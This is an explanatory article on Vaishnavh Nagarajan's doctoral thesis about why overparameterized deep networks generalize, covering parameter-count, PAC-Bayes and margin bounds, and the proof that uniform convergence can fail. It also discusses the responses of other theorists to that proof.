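# Vaishnavh Nagarajan's doctoral thesis on why deep networks generalize

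## The question the thesis asks and how it frames it

A machine learning system learns from examples, and its usefulness depends on how well it handles new ones. A neural network that recognizes images has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training algorithm changes them to make the network's answers match the labels in a training set. The training error is the share of training images that the network still gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among new images from the same source. The difference between the two is called the generalization gap, and a network is said to generalize when the gap is small. Classical statistics gives reasons to expect a large gap when a model has more parameters than training examples, because such a model can fit random quirks in its data as easily as the underlying pattern. Modern networks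 usually have more parameters than examples, yet many of them generalize well.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan studied this discrepancy in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis advised by Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University (technical report CMU-CS-21-122, August 2021). Nagarajan first derives better upper limits on test error, then proves that the mathematical tool behind them can fail, and finally estimates test error from unlabelled data.

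The chapters draw on four papers. Chapter 3 comes from *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), which Nagarajan and Kolter presented at a workshop in 2017. Chapters 4, 5 and 7 come from their *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019), about networks whose outputs barely change under small random changes to the weights. Chapters 8 and 9 follow another 2019 paper by the same pair, on the limits of the standard tool. Chapter 10 follows a 2021 paper by Yiding Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues.

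### A bound that counts parameters

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on test error that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. The simplest classical one depends on two numbers, the parameter count p and the number of training examples m. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it reads:

test error ≤ training error + √(p/m)

For a model with 500 parameters and 50,000 examples, the last term is √0.01, or 0.1, so the test error is at most about ten percentage points above the training error.

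The same formula gives no useful bound for a typical image network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Here p/m is about 33 and its square root about 5.7, so the formula limits the test error to about 570%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The network made no errors on the training set and labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly, a gap of 14.25 percentage points. The training set would need roughly 81 million images for the formula to give a bound that low.

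Theorists had noticed the mismatch decades earlier. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski trace bounds based on parameter counts to work by Baum and Haussler in 1989, and note that even then networks were known to need far fewer examples than the bounds required. In the 1990s Peter Bartlett showed that, for one family of networks, the size of the weights could matter more than their number.

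Nagarajan states the modern puzzle in three parts. The networks are overparameterized, they have no explicit regularization, and they fit the training data with zero error. Each part rules out a possible explanation for why they generalize. If the networks had few parameters, the classical bound would be enough to explain it. A regularizer, meaning a deliberate constraint such as a penalty on large weights, would shrink the set of functions that training can reach. And if training stopped short of a perfect fit, one could suppose that the network had learned the pattern but not the noise.

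The puzzle in this form comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and retrained the same network with the same settings. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. The same architecture, algorithm and number of examples therefore produced a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. The quantity √(p/m) is 5.7 in both cases, and no bound that depends only on the sizes of the network and training set can distinguish them.

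The result held when the experimenters varied the set-up. Networks also fitted images made of random noise. When the experimenters corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily with the fraction. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For their CIFAR-10 inputs, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their CIFAR-10 Inception network.

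The networks generalized even without regularization, so the classical account could not explain their generalization by regularization alone. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all regularizers caused a serious loss, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but accuracy was still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give.

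If nothing in the set-up prevents memorization, the training algorithm must somehow favor solutions that generalize, at least on real data. This tendency is called the algorithm's implicit bias. Chatterjee and Zielinski give a toy example in which a linear model with six weights has to fit four examples. Each example has a private feature that is zero in all the others, and all of them share a sixth feature that predicts the label. The model could memorize the data by using only the private features. But gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its average effect over the examples, so the shared weight grows four times as fast as each private one. If the weights start at zero, they end at 0.8 for the shared feature and 0.2 for each of the four private ones. On a fifth, unseen example, the prediction has the right sign and 80% of the right size. Without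 the shared feature, the same procedure still fits the four examples exactly but can't predict the fifth.

That solution also has the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights) among all exact fits. Zhang and colleagues had shown that this holds for linear models in general when training starts from zero, but they warned against relying too heavily on small norm to explain generalization. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the smallest exact fit from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

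*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. It points out that simple linear models also show benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise and still predicts well, and that decades-old frameworks can account for this formally. The argument weakens the claim that networks are unique, but it does less to settle Nagarajan's question, which is whether a bound on the test error of an actual trained network can be both proved and informative.

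### Uniform convergence, by way of a faulty proof

Most attempts at such a bound have used uniform convergence. Nagarajan introduces it through a short proof that contains a mistake.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. Fix a function f before looking at any data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to f's test error, and the training error is the share of "wrong" among m tosses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

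|test error of f − training error of f| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points, and it does not depend on the number of parameters. If the bound also held with the trained network as f, it would seem to solve the puzzle.

The substitution is invalid because the trained network depends on the training set. A program that stores the training examples in a table and guesses on everything else has zero training error and chance-level test error, yet the faulty proof would imply that the two are within a percentage point of each other. Hoeffding's inequality allows each fixed function a small collection of training sets on which its training error is far from its test error. These training sets differ between functions, so a learner that chooses its function after seeing the data may always choose one whose training error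 is far from its test error on that training set.

Hoeffding's inequality has the form "for every f, with high probability over training sets, the gap is small". The proof requires a stronger statement, with the order changed to "with high probability over training sets, for every f in the class, the gap is small". This guarantee, called uniform convergence, covers whichever function the learner picks, however it picks.

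Requiring the bound to hold for every function at once makes it looser, which is easiest to see for a finite class. For N functions, one adds up the probabilities that the bound fails for each, and ln(2/δ) in the formula becomes ln(2N/δ). A network with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2 to the power 32p functions. The logarithm of that number is proportional to p, so a term of order √(p/m) reappears. For the CIFAR-10 network, this crude count gives a bound on the gap of about 19, or 1,900%. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the same count would give a meaningful bound for any network if the training set were large enough, but would still explain little about why networks do well with the data they actually have.

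Cleverer counting does not help as long as the class contains everything the network can represent. If the class is rich enough to fit arbitrary labels, then for practically any training set it includes a network that labels the training images correctly and most other images wrongly. That network's gap is close to 100%, and a guarantee for every function in the class must cover it, even if training on real labels would never produce it. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion using Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well the functions in a class can match random labels. For networks that match them perfectly, the measure is near its maximum of 1, and bounds based on it become trivial.

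Theorists therefore narrowed the class from all representable functions to those that the training algorithm finds, with high probability, on data from the given distribution. If trained networks all have small weights, for example, it is enough to prove uniform convergence over networks with small weights, which may exclude the bad network of the previous paragraph. The hope behind the first half of the thesis is that a well-chosen restriction will make the bound informative. Nagarajan and Kolter later limited this hope by proving that in some settings even the tightest restriction leaves the bound vacuous.

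### Ways of explaining, and uses for a bound

Nagarajan distinguishes two approaches to explaining why deep networks generalize. In the direct approach, a theorist takes a simple model, such as linear regression, assumes a particular distribution for the data, and works out exactly which solution training finds and what its test error is. In the indirect approach, which the thesis mostly follows, a researcher trains a real network, looks for a property of the trained weights, and then proves that any network with that property generalizes.

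Both approaches leave part of the question unanswered. The direct approach can explain everything about its model, but the model may be far from practice. Chatterjee and Zielinski make this complaint about analyses of infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler method called kernel regression, and point out that one still has to explain why kernel regression generalizes on real labels and fails on random ones. They also object that the indirect approach can leave the decisive step unexplained. Even if small weights imply good generalization, one still has to explain why gradient descent finds small weights on real data and large ones on random data. An indirect explanation is best read as a conditional statement, in which researchers measure the premise and prove that the consequence follows.

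The second distinction is between three purposes Nagarajan names for a bound, which are to explain generalization, to predict test error, and to improve training. These purposes call for different standards. A prediction can use any available data, and only its closeness to the true error matters. If a bound is meant to improve training, an algorithm must be able to compute and reduce it as it runs, and the bound succeeds if the resulting networks make fewer errors. Such a bound could be vacuous and still work well as a penalty, provided that lowering it also lowers the test error.

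Explanation is the most demanding of the three. The bound should ideally be small, but it should also change with the actual generalization gap. Chatterjee and Zielinski list several requirements, some of which they credit to Nagarajan and Kolter. The bound should shrink as the training set grows, reflect that wider networks often generalize better, and apply to the network that training produced rather than an altered copy. Based on the random-label experiment, they add that the bound should depend on the data and ideally rise with label noise.

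These demands are still incomplete, as the hold-out bound shows. This bound comes from setting aside some labelled examples, training the network without them, and then measuring its error on them. Because the network does not depend on the held-out examples, it can be treated as fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and δ = 1%, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the Inception network's true error lies between roughly 12.6% and 15.9%. This is far tighter than any bound uniform convergence had given for such a network, and the method is valid for any architecture and any training algorithm. It is hard to improve on for predicting error, but it does not explain why a network generalizes, because the same steps would give a bound for a good network or a bad one, without reference to how either was produced.

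Nagarajan faults the hold-out bound as an explanation because it uses labelled examples that the learner never had, while the learner found a good function from the training set alone. Nagarajan therefore requires that an explanation use no more knowledge of the data distribution than the learner had. It may use the training set and the weights learned from it, but no fresh samples. The thesis uses "data-dependent" for bounds that meet this requirement and "distribution-dependent" for bounds that use further knowledge of the distribution.

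The rule excludes the hold-out bound, as intended, but it also excludes much more. Suppose networks generalize because natural images have some special structure, and a training set of ordinary size is too small for a theorist to discover that structure. Then no bound that obeys the rule can express the true reason networks generalize. Nagarajan returns to this difficulty at the end of the thesis, where unlabelled data give a reason to question the rule.

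## 2017 to 2019: building better bounds and finding that they grow with more data

Narrowing the class of networks helps only if training on real data produces networks in the narrower class. The first property Nagarajan examined for this purpose, in the 2017 workshop paper with Kolter, was distance from initialization, which is how far training moves the weights from their random starting values. It is calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already used this distance in a bound, but they had trained their networks specifically to keep the bound small. Nagarajan wanted to know whether ordinary training also keeps the distance small.

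### Distance from initialization

Nagarajan trained networks with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied their width, the number of units in each hidden layer. As the networks got wider, the distance the weights moved during training stayed about the same or fell, apart from a slight logarithmic rise in some very wide networks. This is surprising, because a wider network has many more weights that could move. The pattern held for two loss functions and for both true and noisy labels.

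Label noise increased the distance the weights moved, especially with larger training sets. This fits the idea that training has to move the weights further to memorize labels than to learn a pattern. However, the noisy-label runs stopped when the loss was still about a tenth of its initial value, so these runs don't measure how far the weights would move to memorize the labels completely.

Other researchers had measured the size of the weights from zero. Nagarajan uses an untrained network to show that this is misleading, because the norm from zero mostly reflects where training started. Under the standard random initialization, a weight between two hidden layers of width H has a typical size of about 1/√H. The matrix that connects the layers has H² weights, so its norm is about √(H² × 1/H), or √H. In a network with four hidden layers, the product of the squared norms of all the weight matrices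 then grows as H³, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. But the untrained network cannot have overfitted, because it has not been fitted to any data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and its generalization gap is of order 1/√m at any width, where m is the number of training examples.

Measuring the weights' distance from initialization instead of from zero tightens existing bounds by a factor of about the square root of the network's width, which is 32 for a width of 1,024. The improved bounds still grow with width. Nagarajan proved a bound that doesn't depend on width only for networks whose units are all linear. Whether one exists for ordinary networks, and why training keeps the weights so close to initialization, remained open.

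### Noise-resilience and PAC-Bayes

Researchers had also linked generalization to the flatness of the solution. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, tends to find weights where the training loss rises only slowly as the weights change. At such a flat minimum, small random changes to the weights barely change the network's outputs, a property called noise-resilience.

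Flatness and distance can be combined through PAC-Bayes, a family of uniform convergence bounds for randomized networks. A randomized network draws its weights from a probability distribution instead of using fixed values. The theorist chooses one distribution before seeing the data and another after training, and the bound grows with the divergence between them. Nagarajan uses two Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation σ, one centred on the random initialization and one on the trained weights. If r is the distance from initialization, the divergence is r²/2σ². Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound reads:

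test error ≤ training error + r/(σ√m)

Both errors here are the randomized network's. Halving the distance or doubling the noise halves the last term. But too much noise makes the training error large, and a flat minimum can take more noise than a sharp one before this happens.

Two obstacles kept this bound from explaining ordinary networks. The bound covers a randomized network, whereas practitioners use the trained weights without noise. Extending it to the network without noise requires that noise barely affects the outputs on new data, but researchers can observe noise-resilience only on the training data. Earlier work had not overcome these obstacles. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound on MNIST, but for a randomized network whose weights they had further optimized, and Arora and colleagues (2018) obtained a small bound for a compressed copy of the network.

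Two well-known bounds did apply to the trained network itself. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published one in 2017, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro the other in 2018. Both use the margin, which is how much the network's score for the correct class exceeds its best score for any other class. Without logarithms and constants, they have the form:

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (B D √H / γ√m) × (product of spectral norms) × (distance term)

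Here γ is a margin chosen by the theorist, B is the largest size of an input, D is the depth (the number of weight matrices) and H is the width. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound has to include these norms because multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 makes every margin 1,000 times larger without changing any decision. The two bounds differ in how they measure the distance term.

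The difficulty comes from multiplying the layers' spectral norms. These are typically 2 or 3, so the product grows at least as fast as 2^D for a network of depth D. The product is how much a disturbance would grow if every layer stretched it as much as possible. That could happen only if the most-stretched directions of all the layers lined up, which they don't in real networks. For an 11-layer network of width 1,280, this kind of worst-case estimate puts the norm of the tenth layer's output at about 10,000, but Nagarajan measured values at least 100 times smaller.

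Nagarajan removed the randomization without relying on the worst case over all inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues had required that, with probability at least one half, a random change to the weights leave the output almost unchanged on every possible input at once. Nagarajan instead required that, for each input, most random changes leave the output almost unchanged, so the changes that fail can differ from input to input. The share of changes that substantially alter the output on a given input must be below 1/√m instead of one half, but this adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

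### Carrying noise-resilience over to new data

The remaining obstacle was that the new condition also has to hold on test inputs, which an explanation cannot use under the thesis's rule about information. Nagarajan solves this by proving, one layer at a time, that noise-resilience itself generalizes from training inputs to test inputs.

The networks use ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Given an input, the proof uses four quantities for every layer: the norm of the layer's output, the size of its pre-activations, and two measures of how strongly the layer responds to changes in earlier layers. If the output norms and responses are small enough and the pre-activations are far enough from zero, the network is provably resilient on that input.

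Suppose the first hidden layer's output has a norm of at most 10 on every training image. Noise in the first layer's weights changes this norm only slightly, as long as the image's own norm is not unusually large. One can therefore apply a PAC-Bayes bound that counts a norm above 20 as an error, and conclude that few new images exceed 20. On images that stay below 20, the second layer is also resilient to noise, because its response to noise depends on the first layer's output. The same step then applies to the second layer, and so on up to the network's output, where it is applied to the classification margin. A positive margin means a correct answer, so the final step gives a bound on test error.

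The order matters because each layer's resilience depends on the layers below it. Each step loosens the guarantee by a factor of two and adds a small share of inputs on which the property may fail. There are at most four steps per layer, so the total share grows in proportion to depth, and no product of spectral norms appears. The result covers the original network with its trained weights and depends on the data only through the training set.

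### How large the bound is

To test the bound, Nagarajan trained networks of width 40 on 4,096 MNIST images until they classified 99% of the images with a margin of at least 10. For a fair comparison, the older bounds also used distance from initialization. With depth D, the new bound grew as 1.57^D and the spectral-norm bounds grew as 2.15^D. At 28 layers, that is a factor of about 300,000 for the new bound and about two billion for the spectral-norm bounds.

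At ordinary depths, however, the new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the older ones, because it started from a much higher value. Each additional layer improves its position relative to them by a factor of 2.15/1.57, or about 1.37, which compounds to roughly 540 over twenty layers. At depth 28 it was smaller than the older bounds, in a comparison covering 12 training runs. Stochastic gradient descent was unstable at that depth, so Nagarajan switched to the Adam training algorithm and stopped at 95% training accuracy. The deep comparison therefore confirms the trend, but under somewhat different conditions. Even at that depth, none of the bounds was small enough to be informative about test error.

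Most of the excess came from one term, which is inversely proportional to the smallest absolute pre-activation of any hidden unit on any training image. The proof needs this term because a ReLU unit switches on or off when its pre-activation crosses zero. If no unit switches, noise passes through the network as it would through a linear function, and the theorist can calculate its effect. This is guaranteed only if the noise is small compared with the smallest pre-activation. Even an eight-layer network of width 40 produces over a million pre-activations on 4,096 images, and the smallest of so many is likely to be very close to zero. In some wider networks, the computer rounded it to zero, which left the term undefined.

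Nagarajan also calculated two variants to see how much this term mattered. The "5%" variant leaves out the 5% of training images with the smallest pre-activations. The "median" variant leaves out, for each image, the half of each layer's units with the smallest pre-activations. The term was around 100 in the median variant and around 10,000 in the 5% variant, both far below its actual value. In deeper networks, the whole bound calculated with the 5% variant was smaller than every valid bound in the comparison.

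Neither variant is a valid bound, because the theorem requires the condition to hold for every unit on every training image. Both leave out the units that noise is most likely to switch, and once those units switch, the linear calculation no longer describes the network. The variants do suggest where a better proof could tighten the bound most. Arora and colleagues, and Neyshabur and colleagues before them, had allowed a small share of units to switch, but nobody had shown how to combine this with a guarantee for the original network.

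### The effect of more training data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how the bounds change with the size of the training set, and the results changed the direction of the thesis.

They trained fully connected networks with five layers and a width of 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training each network when it classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. A network trained for longer would have larger weights and margins, so varying the stopping point would confound comparisons between training sets.

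| Quantity | Change with training-set size m |
|---|---|
| Test error | falls as m^−0.43 |
| Distance from initialization | grows at least as fast as m^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | grows about as fast as m |
| Spectral-norm bounds | grow at least as fast as m^0.68 |

With ten times as much data, the test error falls to about 37% of its previous value, while the bounds become almost five times larger. All of these bounds have √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples, but the norms in the numerator grow faster. A rough calculation gives nearly the measured rate. The product of the spectral norms grows as m, so if that growth is spread evenly over five layers, each norm grows as m^0.2. The distance term divides distances, which grow as m^0.4, by spectral norms, so it grows as m^0.2. Multiplying this term by the product of the spectral norms and dividing by √m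 gives m^0.7.

The 2017 experiments had already shown the distance from initialization, r, growing at rates between m^0.25 and m^0.4, even without label noise. That growth alone would only have slowed a bound's decline, since r/√m would still fall as m^−0.1 or faster. The product of spectral norms made the bound increase instead. The older bound based on counting parameters, √(p/m), does not increase with m.

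Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to stop the bounds from growing with the training set. They found that two networks that started from the same weights and learned from different samples ended further apart as the samples grew, as did networks that saw the same examples in a different order. Measuring distance from the centre of the trained weights, instead of from the initialization, would therefore not solve the problem. Using the median training margin for γ did not help either, because it counts half of the training examples as errors from the outset and the rest of the bound still grew as m^0.48. With squared error in place of the usual cross-entropy loss, the norms grew at least as fast as m^0.3 while test error fell as m^−0.38.

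Nagarajan also considered whether bounds based on margins might fail for a reason unrelated to uniform convergence. A network might have a simple decision boundary but produce unusually high scores right around its training points, which would make training margins much larger than test margins. But the difference between training and test margins shrank with more data, as m^−0.33, so this could not be the main explanation.

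The bounds did not rise with more data in every setting. With a batch size of 32, they fell as m^−0.23, but test error fell faster, as m^−0.44. In networks with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant. The bounds also failed to track the effect of batch size. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a couple of orders of magnitude. Nagarajan suggests that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the norms without harming the network's predictions. The experiments did not include the thesis's own noise-resilience bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter expected it to behave similarly because its numerator contains nearly the same norms.

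They considered this growth a more serious problem than the size of the bounds. Proofs often use loose constant factors, and a bound that is 100 times too large can still show correctly how the gap depends on the data. But a bound that grows with the training-set size, m, gets this dependence wrong, because its guarantee weakens as examples are added. Nagarajan grants that choosing which trends a bound must reproduce is partly subjective, but treats training-set size as more fundamental than minor variations in other training settings.

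The number of parameters stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so the growth of the norms also suggested a different cause. A better description of what training implicitly controls might still have fixed the bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter began to suspect that the problem was uniform convergence itself, the tool all the bounds relied on.

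## 2019: the proof that uniform convergence can fail, and the replies

Nagarajan and Kolter could conclude that uniform convergence was at fault only if no smaller class of functions would give a useful bound. In Chapter 9 of the thesis, Nagarajan therefore defines the smallest class that could work and proves that in some settings even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

### The tightest possible bound

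The definition fixes one data distribution and one training algorithm, and assumes that the theorist knows both perfectly. The theorist chooses a collection of typical training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, so up to a share δ of unusual sets may be left out. The class then contains only the functions that the algorithm outputs on sets in the collection. For that collection, the bound is

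the largest value of |test error of h − error of h on S|, over every function h in the class and every training set S in the collection

The tightest bound is the smallest that any choice of collection can give. Removing more functions would not help, because the bound would no longer cover some of the networks that training produces on typical data.

The definition pairs each function with every training set in the collection, including sets it did not learn from. As with Hoeffding's inequality, each function may have a few training sets on which its error is misleading. But the theorist can discard only a fraction δ of the training sets, and must discard the same sets for every function. If every learned function has its own misleading set, discarding a few sets cannot remove all the misleading ones.

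### A linear classifier that stores noise

The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has K + N coordinates, where K is small and N is much larger than the number of training examples, m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first K coordinates equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so they reveal the label. The other N coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 8. (The theorem's set-up implies a squared length of about 32, but the proof calculates with about 8. The argument works with either value if N is large enough, and the numbers here follow the proof.)

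The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the sign of the total. All weights start at zero. Training takes a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1, which adds y times each training example to the weights. The K signal weights become 2mu. The N noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

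On any input, the signal weights contribute 2mu · 2yu = 4y, which has the correct sign. The contribution of the noise weights depends on the input:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Score for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 8 | about 12 |
| New example | 4 | close to 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −8 | about −4 |

The weights store the noise vector of each training example, and multiplying that vector by itself gives its squared length, 8. A new example's noise is independent of the stored noise, and independent random vectors in very many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. For 1,000 training examples, with δ and the permitted test error ε both at 1%, the theorem requires about 515,000 noise coordinates. The noise then typically changes a new example's score by about 0.35, too little to outweigh a signal of 4.

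Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal and the label unchanged, makes the stored noise count against the correct label, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

This classifier also reproduces the growth of norms seen on MNIST. After training on m examples, its weights have a norm of about √(12m), so their distance from initialization grows as √m. A bound that divides this distance by √m therefore stays constant as m increases.

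### Why the theorist cannot discard the reversed set

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. Suppose the theorist has chosen some collection of typical training sets, and draw a training set at random. Four things could spoil the argument:

- The set lies outside the collection, with probability at most δ.
- Its reversed version lies outside the collection, also with probability at most δ, because both versions follow the same distribution.
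- The classifier's test error exceeds ε, with probability at most δ.
- The classifier gets some of the reversed examples right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

These probabilities add up to less than 4δ, so with δ = 1%, at least 96% of training sets avoid all four problems. For each of these training sets, the classifier belongs to the class and has a test error of at most ε. The reversed set belongs to the collection, and the classifier's error on it is 100%, which exceeds the test error by at least 1 − ε. This holds for every collection, so no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be smaller than 1 − ε, although the true generalization gap is at most ε.

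In this proof, the uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous even when it covers only classifiers with a test error of at most ε. Networks that fail on new data therefore don't cause the problem, although they do spoil a bound over everything a network can represent. Nagarajan shows that bounds which give each function its own value, such as one based on the size of its weights, fail in the same way for most training sets.

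### Evidence from a trained network, and the limits of the result

The linear example has coordinates set aside for noise, which real data lack. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also trained an ordinary ReLU network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, on points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They trained the network on m points, with m between 4,096 and 65,536, using the same stopping rule as on MNIST. Its test error fell as about m^−0.5.

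They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The points are spread evenly over both spheres, so the moved set is as probable as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 points. Plots showed the decision boundary bulging around each training point, far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Around new points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

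This result depends on the set-up. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network also classified the moved points correctly, and the proof no longer applied. Nagarajan argues informally that the bounds theorists use in practice would fail even then, because they have to hold for many distributions at once, and one of those could have its spheres inside smaller bulges. In another example, an infinitely wide network with exponential units, the number of noise coordinates can be much smaller than the number of examples, m, because it needs to grow only as the logarithm of m.

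All three settings are constructed examples. They show that uniform convergence can fail for models trained by gradient descent, but not that it fails for networks trained on photographs. The proof requires a change to the training set that keeps its probability the same but reverses the network's predictions, and Nagarajan does not identify one for MNIST or CIFAR-10. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization.

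The core theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie from the test error in either direction. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far the test error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan gives a separate argument for the two main ways of turning these into bounds for a network without noise. One method adds terms for how much the noise changes the network's error, as the thesis's own noise-resilience bound does. In the linear example, any such bound is at least about 0.22 when ε is small. The other method relies on margins to absorb the noise, and its bounds are again close to 1. Nagarajan suspects that no other method would give a truly one-sided bound, but does not prove it.

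From these examples Nagarajan conjectures that the weights of a trained deep network split into a simple part and a noisy part. The simple part decides the output on almost all new inputs, and a uniform convergence bound for this part alone could be small. The noisy part stores meaningless details of the training set. It hardly affects new inputs, but it distorts the decision boundary in small regions near the training data. This might explain why theorists had obtained small bounds for compressed or randomized networks, since compression and added noise may both suppress the noisy part. The conjecture fits the sphere experiment, but nobody had tested it on networks trained on ordinary images when Nagarajan proposed it.

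### Whether a two-sided failure matters

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the theorem concerns the wrong kind of error. Guaranteeing that a model predicts well requires showing that bad models are unlikely to do well on the training data. The reversed set is instead an unlucky sample on which a good model does badly. In their view, the example rules out uniform convergence only as a way of proving that a model is poor.

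Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that shrinking the class cannot settle the one-sided case. If an algorithm generalizes well, defining the class as the functions with low test error immediately gives a small one-sided bound. But this bound explains nothing, because defining the class requires already knowing that the test error is low. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro agree with Nagarajan and Kolter that existing proofs in effect bound both directions. Their objection therefore leaves open whether a future one-sided technique could work, but it does not defend the existing bounds.

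### Changing what uniform convergence applies to

In other replies, researchers accept the theorem and look for a way around its conditions. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. The original classifier's generalization gap equals the substitute's gap plus the differences between the two classifiers' test errors and between their training errors. Uniform convergence only has to bound the substitute's gap.

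Their example uses inputs made of 2d bits. The classifier labels an input correctly unless it is a training example with every bit flipped. Such inputs are extremely rare, so the test error is tiny, but the classifier gets the flipped training set wrong. The two-sided bound therefore approaches 1, as in the thesis. To build the substitute, they randomly redraw the first k bits of every training example and average over the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected test error unchanged and raises the training error very slightly. It also removes enough information about the training set for uniform convergence to work. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits, their formula limits the expected gap to about 1.4% when k is 20.

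The theorem still stands, because uniform convergence is used only to bound the substitute. A suitable substitute is hard to find. Negrea and colleagues point out that the argument becomes circular if the substitute does not depend on the training set at all, since its generalization gap is then zero and the other terms contain the original problem. In their second example, linear regression, the substitute is fitted to labels without noise, which a theorist can construct only by knowing the true relationship between inputs and labels.

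Zhou and colleagues instead keep the learned predictor and change the class. They study linear regression with a few useful features, a huge number of junk features and noisy labels. Many solutions fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest norm has an expected squared error on new data that approaches σ², the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

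They first extend the negative result to this setting. The simplest case has only junk features. A predictor trained on the data with every feature negated outputs −Y on the original inputs, where Y is the correct label. Its average squared error on the original training set is therefore the average of (−Y − Y)², or 4σ², while its test error is about σ². Any two-sided bound must be at least the difference, about 3σ², which is three times the test error it is supposed to explain.

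The failure disappears if the class contains only low-norm predictors that fit the training set exactly. The predictor learned from reversed data does not fit the original set, so it is excluded. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst test error in the class approaches α²σ², where σ² is the unavoidable error. A predictor with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has, in the limit, an error at most 21% above σ². This class depends on the sample, which the thesis's definition of uniform convergence does not allow, but Zhou and colleagues note that textbooks have long used the term for such guarantees.

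The positive result requires precise constants. An earlier general bound of this type had a factor of 200,000 log³(m) where the argument needs a factor of 1. The proof also depends on special features of linear regression, and extending it to deep networks would require a new argument.

### Limits on other kinds of bound

Bartlett and Long prove that even techniques other than uniform convergence cannot always give an informative bound from the trained model. They consider bounds that depend only on the learned model, the number of examples and the confidence level, and that do not worsen too quickly as examples are added. For the smallest-norm solution in linear regression, any such bound that is valid for a broad set of distributions must sometimes exceed a fixed constant, even though the model's avoidable error shrinks to zero.

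The proof compares two situations that produce the same distribution of learned models. In the first, inputs come from a limited pool, so training inputs often reappear at test time and fitting their noisy labels substantially increases test error. In the second, no input appears twice, and fitting noisy labels is harmless. A bound calculated from the model therefore has the same distribution of values in both situations, so if it is valid in the first, it must be loose in the second.

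Bartlett and Long's theorem extends the negative result beyond uniform convergence. They state that it holds no matter how a theorist derives the bound, although *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes it as covering only uniform convergence.

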